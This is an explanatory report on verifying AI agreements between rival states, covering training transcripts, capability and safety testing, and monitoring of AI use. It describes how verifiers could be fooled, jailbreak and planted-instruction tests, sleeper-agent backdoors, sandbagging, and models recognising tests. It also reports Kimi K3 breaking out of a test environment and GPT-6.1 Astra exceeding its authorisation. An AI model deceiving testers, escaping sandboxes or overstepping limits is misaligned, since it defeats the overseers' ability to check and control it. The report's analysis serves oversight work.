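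The verifier would do the re-running on a trusted cluster like the one Baker and colleagues propose.

A transcript covers only the runs that the developer reports. To detect unreported runs, Shavit proposes that each chip record a hash of the weights in its memory at random moments. Inspectors could then pick a chip and demand a transcript that accounts for each hash. He calculated that a verifier would have to inspect about 770 chips a year, out of a stock of 100,000 H100s, for a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. This assumes that each chip records a hash every ten days on average and that its owner cannot tamper with the recording software undetected. Many of the chips sold before 2023 lack the security features this scheme needs.

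### How many segments to re-run

If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the verifier re-runs *n* segments chosen at random, the chance of picking at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the developer has falsified 100 of them. A verifier who re-runs 29 random segments, or 2.9% of the training, has a 1 − 0.9²⁹ = 95% chance of picking a false one. If the developer has falsified only 10, the verifier needs to re-run about 300 segments, or 30% of the training, for the same chance. If only one is false, 29 segments will include it about 3% of the time.

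The number of re-runs depends on the share of false segments, not the total number of segments, so shorter segments reduce the compute needed for checking. Re-running 29 of 10,000 segments would repeat only 0.3% of the training, but the developer would have to store 10,000 checkpoints, or 10 petabytes for a 1-terabyte model.

The formula assumes that the verifier chooses segments at random after the developer has committed to the transcript, and that re-running a false segment always exposes it. If re-running exposes a false segment only half the time, the 95% in the example drops to 77%. The formula also treats the picks as independent, which slightly understates the chance of detection when the sample is a large part of the run.

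### Was the declared data used, and was anything added?

A developer might skip data it claims to have used, for instance to save money on required safety training. It might also train on data it never declared. Choi and colleagues found that a verifier needs different evidence for each.

To check that the developer used the declared data, the verifier tests for a short-lived kind of memory. Just after training on a text, a model predicts it slightly better than similar text it has not seen. The verifier takes 1% of the text in each segment and compares how well the checkpoints before and after the segment predict it. This test and the check on the data order add about 1.3% to the computing used in training, not counting re-runs. The researchers tried the test on a 124-million-weight GPT-2 model trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. It distinguished segments that used all the declared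 data from ones that skipped as little as 5% of it.

They also found the memory effect in published models with up to 1 billion weights. The effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging, but it weakened towards the end of training. Llama 3.1 405B is about 400 times larger than the largest of these models.

Undeclared data is harder to detect because the verifier has no copy of the text to test. The researchers added programming code to one segment of the GPT-2 run, making up 5% of that segment's data and 0.3% of the whole run, or about 24 million tokens. The memory test missed it. However, the weights had moved further during that segment than during neighbouring ones, which made it suspicious, and re-running it confirmed the addition.

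Choi and colleagues concede that their method would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments, and that amount might be enough to matter. For example, 100 million tokens on dangerous biology would make up 0.001% of a run on 10 trillion tokens. If the developer put them all into one of 1,000 segments, the verifier would probably see nothing odd, and re-running 29 segments chosen at random would have a 3% chance of including that one.

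### Forged transcripts

The transcript grew out of "proof of learning", which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues devised partly to settle who had trained a stolen model (*Proof-of-Learning*, 2021). The owner keeps a log of checkpoints, and a verifier repeats some of the training steps between them. Jia and colleagues argued that faking such a log would take at least as much computing as training the model. But Fang, Jia and colleagues showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) that forgers could do it with much less, and concluded that nobody can make the method provably secure without a better theory of how training works.

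Choi and colleagues designed their protocol to withstand the forgery methods published by then, but they presented it as a first proposal and expected new attacks. Verifying an agreement is also harder than settling ownership. Someone who steals a model gains nothing by forging a training log if the forgery costs more than training the model would. Shavit points out that a government hiding a prohibited run might be willing to pay double. He suggests that verifiers keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does, since the developer has to commit to its transcript before it knows what they will look for.

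*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed resistance to forgery as an unsolved problem. Baker and colleagues did the same in 2025 and called for tests to detect code and data designed to fool checks that re-run only part of the training.

### Computations that do not repeat exactly

Because honest re-runs never match perfectly, the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a cheat can try to hide within them. In an example from *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia's A100 correctly computes a short sum as 0.002, while the newer L40S adds the numbers in a different order and gets 0. Such differences add up over a long run. But *SciCheck* (2026) notes that a few training steps are repeatable up to rounding noise if the starting weights and the order of the data are fixed, so a verifier can still check short segments.

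One solution is to remove the differences. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports identical training runs on three types of Nvidia GPU, but the developer has to store a large record of rounding decisions. Badash and colleagues avoid storing this record by working out how each type of GPU adds and rounds, then repeating its calculations on an ordinary processor. They matched every bit of the GPU's results when multiplying 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. Training consists mostly of such multiplications, but they did not reproduce a whole run, and ordinary processors are much slower at this work.

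The verifier could instead measure how much honest runs differ and reject any run that differs by more. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) did this for post-training, using ten GPUs and models for text and images. It compared gradients, the changes to the weights that the chips calculate at each step. The method caught every instance of skipped data and three other shortcuts. It also withstood an attack designed to stay within the tolerance. The same attack defeated both the original proof of learning and Choi and colleagues' method in at least one setting. *OVIG*'s method added 14.3% to the computing.

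With a fixed set-up, the method wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest results. If the rate were 0.5% for each segment, an audit of 29 segments could wrongly flag an honest developer about one time in seven, so the verifier would have to repeat a failed check before accusing the developer.

Su and colleagues had in mind a company that pays a cloud provider to post-train a model and wants the provider to follow the company's recipe. Under an arms-control agreement, the suspect is instead the party that writes the recipe. It could follow the declared recipe on one copy of a model and secretly train another copy on something else.

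### When the model writes its own training data

Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning. Its first step is to compute a seed from the data before training, but in reinforcement learning the model writes much of the data during training, in its attempts at simulated tasks. They describe a version for data that arrives in large batches, in which the developer commits to each batch before training on it, but a commitment does not show where the batch came from.

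A verifier would therefore also have to check that the declared model wrote the attempts. It could have the model regenerate a sample of them, because inference is easier to reproduce than training. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), written partly with agreements between rival nations in mind, describes how an operator could report extra information with each output so that a re-run either matches exactly or fails.

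The verifier would still need to check the tasks. An attempt may involve a simulated computer network, a program that runs the model's code, or a second model that marks the answer, and the verifier would need working copies of all of them. It would also have to read the scoring rules. For example, a simulated network built to teach a model to find security flaws could reward the model for repairing the flaws or for exploiting them, and the text of its attempts might look much the same at first.

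The memory test would probably also work less well on a model's own writing, which the model can already predict easily. Choi and colleagues did not test this case.

### The distillation disputes

American and Chinese companies are already arguing about what went into each other's models, and they have no training transcripts to settle the dispute. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of distilling its model Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). In July, researchers dismissed US claims that Moonshot had stolen intellectual property for its Kimi K3 model, citing a lack of evidence, according to Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026). On 30 September OpenAI also accused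 Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

The most detailed accusation came earlier in September, in a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies allege that six Chinese companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. They say the companies went through resellers that hide who the customer is. The entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the models and skills the two companies allegedly copied, but include no logs that an outsider could examine.

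Some of the dates in the entry also cannot be right as written. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the US distillation allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines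 used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data.

An accusation of distillation combines several claims, and different parties hold the evidence for each.

| Claim | Who holds the evidence | What an outsider could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sent millions of requests to an American model | The American company, in its logs | A good deal, if the company opened its logs and could show that it had not edited them |
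| A particular Chinese company was behind the requests | Resellers, payment firms, intelligence services | Little, without their records |
| The answers went into a particular model | The Chinese company, in its training data | At best a hint from the finished model; much more from a transcript |
| The answers account for the model's abilities | Probably nobody | Almost nothing, short of training the model again without them |

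The hint from the finished model would come from a version of the memory test. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so an American company could download one and test whether it predicts the answers in the company's logs better than similar answers that nobody outside has seen. But a model's memory of a text fades as training continues, and the company would have only the final weights. A positive result also would not show how the text got into the training data, since Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers also buy logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts.

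With a transcript, inspectors could use a trusted cluster to search the declared data for the disputed answers, although paraphrased answers would be harder to match. If the Chinese company had not declared the answers, inspectors would have to look for undeclared data, which may be a small share of the total. At 1,000 tokens each, Anthropic's 16 million exchanges would be 16 billion tokens, about 0.2% of a 10-trillion-token pre-training run. That much text would probably matter most in post-training, where transcripts are weakest.

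## Can one state test what a rival's model can do, and whether it is safe?

Even a complete and accurate training transcript would not show what the finished model can do. Developers mostly find that out by testing it. An agreement to halt work on models that can, for example, break into well-defended computer networks would therefore also depend on tests. A foreign tester would need access to the model, and the kind of access limits what the tests can reveal.

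| Access | What a foreign tester can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Published results | Read the developer's own scores | Tests the developer left out; whether the model met the questions in training |
| Paid access over the internet | Run its own tests on the public service | The weights; the model without the company's filters; changes the company makes overnight |
| Downloaded weights | Run the model on its own servers as often as it likes, strip out the safeguards, retrain it | Unreleased models and the developer's private tools |
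| Supervised access | Test an unreleased model, perhaps with its filters off, while the developer watches | Whatever the developer does not offer |
| Weights in a facility both sides trust | Nearly everything that downloaded weights allow, on an unreleased model, without taking a copy away | Models the developer keeps out of the facility |

Paid and supervised access also let the company read the tester's questions. A government that tests for weapon-making skills would reveal its concerns to its rival, and the developer could train the next model on the same questions. Downloading the weights avoids this. No testing facility that rivals would accept exists yet, and neither does the trusted cluster for re-running work. However, NIST, the US standards agency, has announced an agreement between its AI testing office and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for analysing data its owner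 keeps private.

### American tests of Chinese models

The best example so far of one state testing another's AI is the work of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results.

| Model | Published | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Behind the best US model on almost every test, and much easier to misuse |
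| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | December 2025 | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind the leading US models |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | Comparable to GPT-5.2, a US model about six months older |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | Far behind the best US models at cyberattacks |

In the 2025 evaluation, CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model then complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also planted malicious instructions where AI agents would read them. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on leading American models, and some sent out users' login details in the simulation.

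The V4 Pro evaluation shows why a government might not want to rely on published results. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) put the gap at eight months. CAISI chose its nine tests before seeing any results. Two of them were not public, so V4 Pro is unlikely to have been trained on their answers. V4 Pro scored 74% on a public set of programming problems, five points below Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and 44% on CAISI's unpublished programming test, 16 points below. Training on the public problems might explain some of the wider gap on the unpublished test, but that test may be harder in ways that favour Opus 4.6.

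CAISI combined the nine tests with a method from school examinations, which gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty on the same scale:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))

V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. A single ability score is convenient for measuring a lag in months, but it averages over large differences between skills. V4 Pro nearly matched the American models in mathematics but did badly on abstract puzzles. For an agreement, particular dangerous skills would matter more than the average.

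Other testers have reached different conclusions. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* remarked that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that an independent index shows a steady gap between the two countries while CAISI's chart shows a widening one. In November 2026 an Israeli company, A Security, asked models to find 14 flaws planted in each of several simulated web applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them per run, more than any of the five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The results do not really conflict, because the Chinese models were newer than those CAISI had tested, the task was different, and the test included no Anthropic model, but each government could point to a respectable test that suited it.

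### The Kimi K3 test and the Chinese response

CAISI tested Kimi K3 jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) soon after Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for releasing the weights. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted.

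One test, ExploitBench, gives a model a known flaw in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser and scores how much control over the machine its attack gains. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the best American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The American models gained full control in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

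On the day the results appeared, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian credited China's progress to "self-reliance" and objected to "politicizing and instrumentalizing" technology. He was responding to an American official's claim that Moonshot had distilled an Anthropic model, not to the test (Gokce, 2026, *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'*). A day earlier, *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (Global Times, 2026) made a similar argument and cited the state news agency Xinhua, which said evaluations placed K3 close to the world's leading closed models in overall intelligence. K3 could be close to those models in general ability but not in its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

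Beijing has some reason to distrust CAISI as a tester. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek results, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed that American AI dominates. An agreement would require the tested state to accept the results, and China seems unlikely to accept them from CAISI when the secretary who oversees it presents them this way.

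CAISI needed no permission for any of these tests, since the developers had put their weights or a public service online. This access may not last. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and a draft rule from China's commerce ministry could restrict the overseas deployment of "world-leading" models.

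Chinese testers already face this problem with the strongest American models, which are closed. In the GLM-5.2 and K3 evaluations, CAISI could test these American models with their outer safeguards switched off, which the public versions do not allow. A Chinese institute would at best have access to the public versions, and Anthropic has kept Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models at cyberattacks, out of general release. Neither government can test models that the other country's companies use only internally, though parties to an agreement would have most reason to worry about those.

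### Why a test gives a minimum

A successful test shows that a model can do a task, but a failed one doesn't show that it can't, because the tester may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Test results are therefore only a lower bound on what a model can do.

A model's test score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that humans can solve completely. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory. If a treaty restricted models that scored above 80% on the test, whether it covered Astra would depend on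 the choice of harness.

The foundation treats the lower score as the like-for-like figure, which makes sense for ranking models. CAISI likewise gave every model in its V4 Pro evaluation the same agent software and budget. But a verifier who wants to know how dangerous a model could be needs the highest score anyone can get from it, and the developer knows best how to get it. The foundation had access to OpenAI's features, which a foreign inspector might not have.

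Small choices in how a test is run can also change the score. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a prompt from the developer that mostly told the model how to lay out its answer raised scores on the mathematics tests by 5% to 10%. CAISI also reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, with an uncertainty of 0.9 points. Two weeks later, the joint report on K3 gave 24% for the same model on the same test, with no explanation for the change.

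A test can also miss a capability by chance. K3 attempted the simulated company network ten times and completed all 32 steps once. If its true success rate is 10%, all ten attempts would fail about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and the institutes would have reported that the model could not finish. At that rate, a 95% chance of seeing at least one success would take 29 attempts, or about 300 if the true rate were 1%. An attacker who needs to get in only once can keep trying, and can use more than the 100 million tokens the institutes allowed for each attempt.

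A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests, or the model could do badly without such training. Researchers call this sandbagging.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

Checking hashes and re-running answers can help show which model is on a declared machine, but testers also need to know which version to test. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because a listing on an online marketplace for AI models suggested that Z.ai gave customers that version. It repeated two of Z.ai's published results to check its set-up, and warned that Z.ai's own service might behave differently, especially on safeguards.

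Someone who pays to use a model over the internet may not know whose computers, or which copy of the model, produced the answers. A Security had to tie DeepSeek's model to one hosting provider because earlier runs through another had often fallen back on alternatives.

Developers sometimes deliberately weaken a model before releasing it. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before its release in November 2026, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. This is probably good for everyone's security, but it also means that an outsider who tests the public Hy4 learns little about what the original version could do, or whether anyone kept it. A state could comply with a rule on released models while keeping the stronger version. Even if the public and internal versions are identical when tested, brief post-training could later restore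 a skill or add a new one.

### Testing for safety

Capability tests measure what a model can do when testers try to draw out its abilities. Alignment is about how the model behaves the rest of the time. It roughly means that the model acts as its developers intend, including in situations they did not foresee. No test can include all of those situations, so a good result is evidence of alignment only to the extent that the test resembles them.

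A model's behaviour can change with the language of the question. CAISI (2025) measured how often Kimi K2 Thinking repeated Chinese Communist Party positions on a set of political questions. The rate was about 26% in Chinese, about 7% in English, and almost zero in Spanish and Arabic. Testers who worked only in English would have missed most of the effect. CAISI knew to look for it because censorship in Chinese models is expected.

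Deliberately hidden behaviour is harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to find it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The same concern applies to American models.

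Tests can miss rare misbehaviour even when nobody has hidden anything. Suppose a model does something harmful once in a million requests. A test of 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of showing it, but it would happen about 100 times a day in a service that handles 100 million daily requests.

### Models that recognise a test

More testing would help with rare behaviour if models behaved the same way in tests as in use, but many can tell the two apart, so they could behave differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

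Some models say, unprompted, that they may be in a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report it published with the model in September 2025, says the model did this in about 13% of the transcripts from its automated audits. That figure counts only suspicions the model wrote down. When researchers suppressed the patterns inside the model associated with such suspicion, it misbehaved somewhat more in some tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, reports that Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, saw so many such remarks from an early version that it thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

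None of this shows that the models were hiding bad intentions, but it makes a good result harder to interpret, though a bad result is still informative. Developers try to make their tests more lifelike, for instance by basing them on real customers' conversations. A foreign inspector has no such conversations, so its tests would probably be easier for a model to recognise than the developer's.

A developer's own tests can still find serious problems. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. No outside body is reported to have repeated the tests. Other governments know of the problem because the Wall Street Journal found out. If OpenAI had released the model despite the same results, those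 governments could not have learned of the tests unless an insider told them.

### Testing together

National AI institutes have been trying out joint tests for about two years, so far among friendly countries. In late 2024 the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet around the time of its release. The companies took part voluntarily and decided what the testers could see.

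Ten members, including the United States, the European Union and Japan but not China, founded an international network of such institutes the same year. For its first joint exercise, experts from several institutes tested the same open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B. According to a US Commerce Department fact sheet, the exercise showed how minor differences in method could affect the results. If allies testing the same model have that difficulty, rivals would need to agree in advance on the prompts, tools, budgets and number of attempts. Otherwise, the tested side could dispute any result it disliked. NIST says the network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, has since published a list of key practices and open questions.

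Washington and Beijing could start by comparing testing methods, as Bessent expected them to do in their dialogue, which would not require either side to hand over a model. Both governments could also run the same tests on an open-weight model from each country and see whether their scores agree, which would at least separate disputes over method from disputes over honesty. Such work needs secure laboratories. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the British institute, although it did not try to attack other companies' websites.

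### Verifying the process, or doing without

Some people would accept that nobody can verify safety directly and verify instead that developers followed an agreed process. The process would include shared tests and a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators of nuclear plants and railways have long asked for these. For AI it might work like this:

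1. The developer registers a hash of the finished model.
2. Inspectors then draw tests at random from an agreed pool, so that the developer cannot prepare for the particular ones.
3. Testers from both sides run them, after an agreed amount of effort to get the model's best performance.
4. The developer submits its safety case, and reviewers from the other side raise objections that it must answer.

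Inspectors could check nearly all of this. They could confirm that the tests took place on the registered model and produced the reported scores, but not that the safety case is right. Still, the process would catch careless developers and make it harder to hide a result like GPT-6.1 Astra's. It also has an advantage over most arms control, because a government gains nothing from an AI its own developers cannot control. A government might still skip slow or expensive steps if it thought it was losing a race.

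Barnett and Thiergart (2024) gave an early statement of the opposing view in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They accepted that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities and help assess the risk that people will misuse it. But they argued that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound, reliably forecast what future models will do, or robustly assess the risk from AI systems acting on their own, and so should not be the main way of keeping AI safe. On this view, a verified process could do harm by giving governments confidence in a model that nobody understands.

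The evidence since 2024 mostly supports their argument about the limits of testing. The choice of harness still changes scores by tens of points. Since they wrote, models' ability to recognise tests has become a bigger worry. Better ways of examining a model's inner workings could weaken their case, but the UN board's scientists do not yet consider these methods reliable enough.

The two views differ more over passed tests than failed ones. If an agreement bans the release of any model that shows a certain dangerous skill, a failed test is enough to show that the ban applies, and both sides could confirm the result by running the test again. An agreement that lets a developer proceed once its model has passed relies on weaker evidence, supplied by the party with the most reason to want a pass. States that accepted Barnett and Thiergart's argument would want a limit that applies whatever the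 test results, on something inspectors can measure, such as the amount of computing used in training.

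## Can the use of AI systems be monitored after release?

A limit on training would not affect the models that already exist or what people do with them. How much an outsider can learn about that use depends mostly on whose computers run the model. A company that serves its model over the internet receives all the requests and can look through them. If people can download the weights, they can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they do with it. A government or laboratory that uses a model only inside its own buildings knows how the model is used, but has little reason to tell anyone.

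### What a provider sees, and what another state can confirm

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group of hackers, which it named GTG-1002, was using Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the method. An operator gave a target to a program the group had written, which split the attack into small tasks for many copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate in isolation, and the operators claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. The group targeted about 30 companies and government agencies and got into a handful.

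Anthropic could reconstruct the operation in detail. At the peak, the group sent several requests a second, far faster than anyone could type. Claude took in much more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was sorting stolen files. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. The company could also see when people stepped in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approved the attack.

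Anthropic detected the group only after the attack had gone on long enough to stand out, and it could not see what the hackers did with other companies' models. Readers also cannot tell from the report how many similar groups went unnoticed.

Other governments could confirm very little of Anthropic's report that Chinese hackers had used its AI in an online attack. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a reprint from the New York Times, noted that Anthropic had not named the targets or explained how it identified the hackers, whom it called Chinese state-sponsored "with high confidence". The Chinese foreign ministry's Lin Jian objected to "accusations made without evidence". *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* noted that the report also left out indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other defenders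 can search for in their own systems.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some of the reasons for attributing the campaign to China in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The hackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and the targets were ones China's Ministry of State Security would want. They mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he had more evidence that he could not disclose, and that Anthropic had shared the technical traces privately with partners. But another country's hackers could imitate the working hours, and Beijing had no access to the rest of the evidence. A victim could confirm that someone had broken in, but would need Anthropic's logs to know that Claude had done it.

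Anthropic has since published more in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes indicators of compromise. In one case, a Russian-speaking operator spied on Ukrainian officials and drone makers, partly by taking over the Wi-Fi systems of companies that serve hotels. Microsoft had described the same technique in July, so outsiders could compare the accounts of two companies with separate data. Both companies are American, which would limit how much the comparison reassured the Russian or Chinese government.

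Provider records also do not reliably identify the user. In one case, criminals ran attacks for about three weeks using stolen access keys, so the account belonged to the victim of the theft. Anthropic adds that an operation's sophistication no longer shows who is behind it, because individuals can now run campaigns that used to require a team of specialists.

A foreign government can at least test the public service, for instance to see whether it refuses to help with attacks. But Baker and colleagues point out that a dishonest operator might recognise the tester from its network address or its questions and answer differently. An agreement could also oblige providers to report serious misuse to all parties and include indicators of compromise. The other governments could check the reported cases, but not whether the provider had left any out.

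The most capable users may avoid these services altogether. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group wanting to hack with AI would be better off building its own system. She suspected that GTG-1002 had wanted the US government to notice. Nobody outside the group can test that suspicion, but her point about building in-house is sound, because Anthropic would have had nothing to detect if the group had run a model on its own computers.

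### After the weights have been downloaded

The developer of an open-weight model receives no logs from people who download it, and cannot ban them or repair the safeguards they remove. Only the effects of their use remain visible. In an attack, the victim can record the speed and order of the intruder's actions. These records may show that software carried out the attack, but they seldom show which model was used. The attack method Anthropic documented in 2025 has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, and anyone can download programs that supply much of the same scaffolding.

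Text might carry more evidence if the model marks it. Watermarking software usually uses a secret key to slightly favour some tokens over others that would fit about as well. A detector with the same key checks how often the favoured tokens appear. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make their output detectable as AI-generated. Anthropic watermarks all text from Claude models released after that date, and Google has used the same approach, SynthID-Text, in Gemini since 2024.

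Text watermarks are hard to detect in short passages. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two small open-weight models, because nobody outside the companies can test the deployed systems. Set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text, the detector recognised 39% of marked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. On programming code it did little better than chance, because code leaves the model few free choices. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) found that paraphrasing defeated the detector on 58 of the 59 texts in which it had initially found SynthID-Text.

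The user of an open-weight model can avoid the mark without paraphrasing, because the software that picks each token adds the mark, and the user controls that software and can switch the mark off. In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) instead changed the last layer of the model's weights so that the model itself gives certain tokens a higher probability. They tested 200-token passages from two models with 7 billion weights, again with a 1% false-alarm rate.

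| What happened to the model or text | Share of marked text that the detector found |
|---|---|
| Nothing | At least 99% |
| Another model paraphrased the text | 91% for one model, 79% for the other |
| A user trained the model further on following instructions | About 100% of news-style text, but 70% of answers to instructions |

This is a big improvement, but it works only if the developer keeps the unmarked weights secret, so it cannot help with models that are already public. Further training on web text gradually removes the mark. Users also often merge the weights of several models, which can remove it too. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) proposes what it calls the first mark designed to survive merging.

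The larger problem for an agreement is that watermarking depends on the developer's cooperation. A state planning a propaganda campaign would use an unmarked model, so the absence of a watermark is not evidence that AI wasn't used. When a watermark is present, it identifies the model but not the user, so propaganda with the watermark of a Chinese open-weight model could come from anyone with a few chips.

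Detectors that look for machine-like style don't need a watermark, but they provide weaker evidence. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested nine of them, with thresholds set to wrongly flag 1% of human writers. When the study altered the human texts as well as the AI texts, that rate reached 98% in the worst case.

Even a 1% false positive rate is too high for searching a large amount of text. Suppose a government scans a million posts of 200 tokens each, and 10,000 of them come from a model with a SynthID-Text watermark. At the rates Nemecek and colleagues measured, the government would find 3,900 of those and wrongly flag 9,900 others.

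The release of a model's weights is much easier to monitor than their use, because anyone can see when a developer posts them for public download. A ban on publishing certain models would therefore be easy to check, at least if the developer published under its own name. The other side would learn of a violation quickly, but nobody could recall the copies already downloaded.

### Use that never leaves the building

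Governments and laboratories can also run models without offering them to anyone. Baker and colleagues give disinformation farms, cyberattacks and unsafe research as examples of uses that a check of public products would miss.

Military use is even harder to monitor. It became the subject of an unwritten pledge in November 2026, which Bessent described after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The only wording is what he told CNBC, in two versions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that people should take part in "any military decisions" AI makes, and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a commander orders an attack and AI then picks every target, that satisfies the second version but probably not the first.

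Suppose the parties agreed on the stricter version, and the same factory made two attack drones. One sends its operator a picture of the target and waits for approval. The other sends the same picture but fires as soon as its software is confident enough. Both have the same airframe, camera and radio, so a satellite photograph or a captured wreck without readable memory would not distinguish them. Intercepted radio traffic would show a link to an operator in both cases. A strike made while the other side was jamming the drone's radio would suggest that nobody had approved it at that moment, but the operator might have approved the target earlier.

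Inspectors could examine a weapon's software, but this would show an enemy how to defeat the weapon, and the owner could load a different version after the inspectors left. The victims of GTG-1002 had the same difficulty, since they could not tell whether a person had approved an intrusion or Claude had launched it alone. Anthropic could tell because it ran the model on its own computers, and no outsider has that access inside a foreign army.

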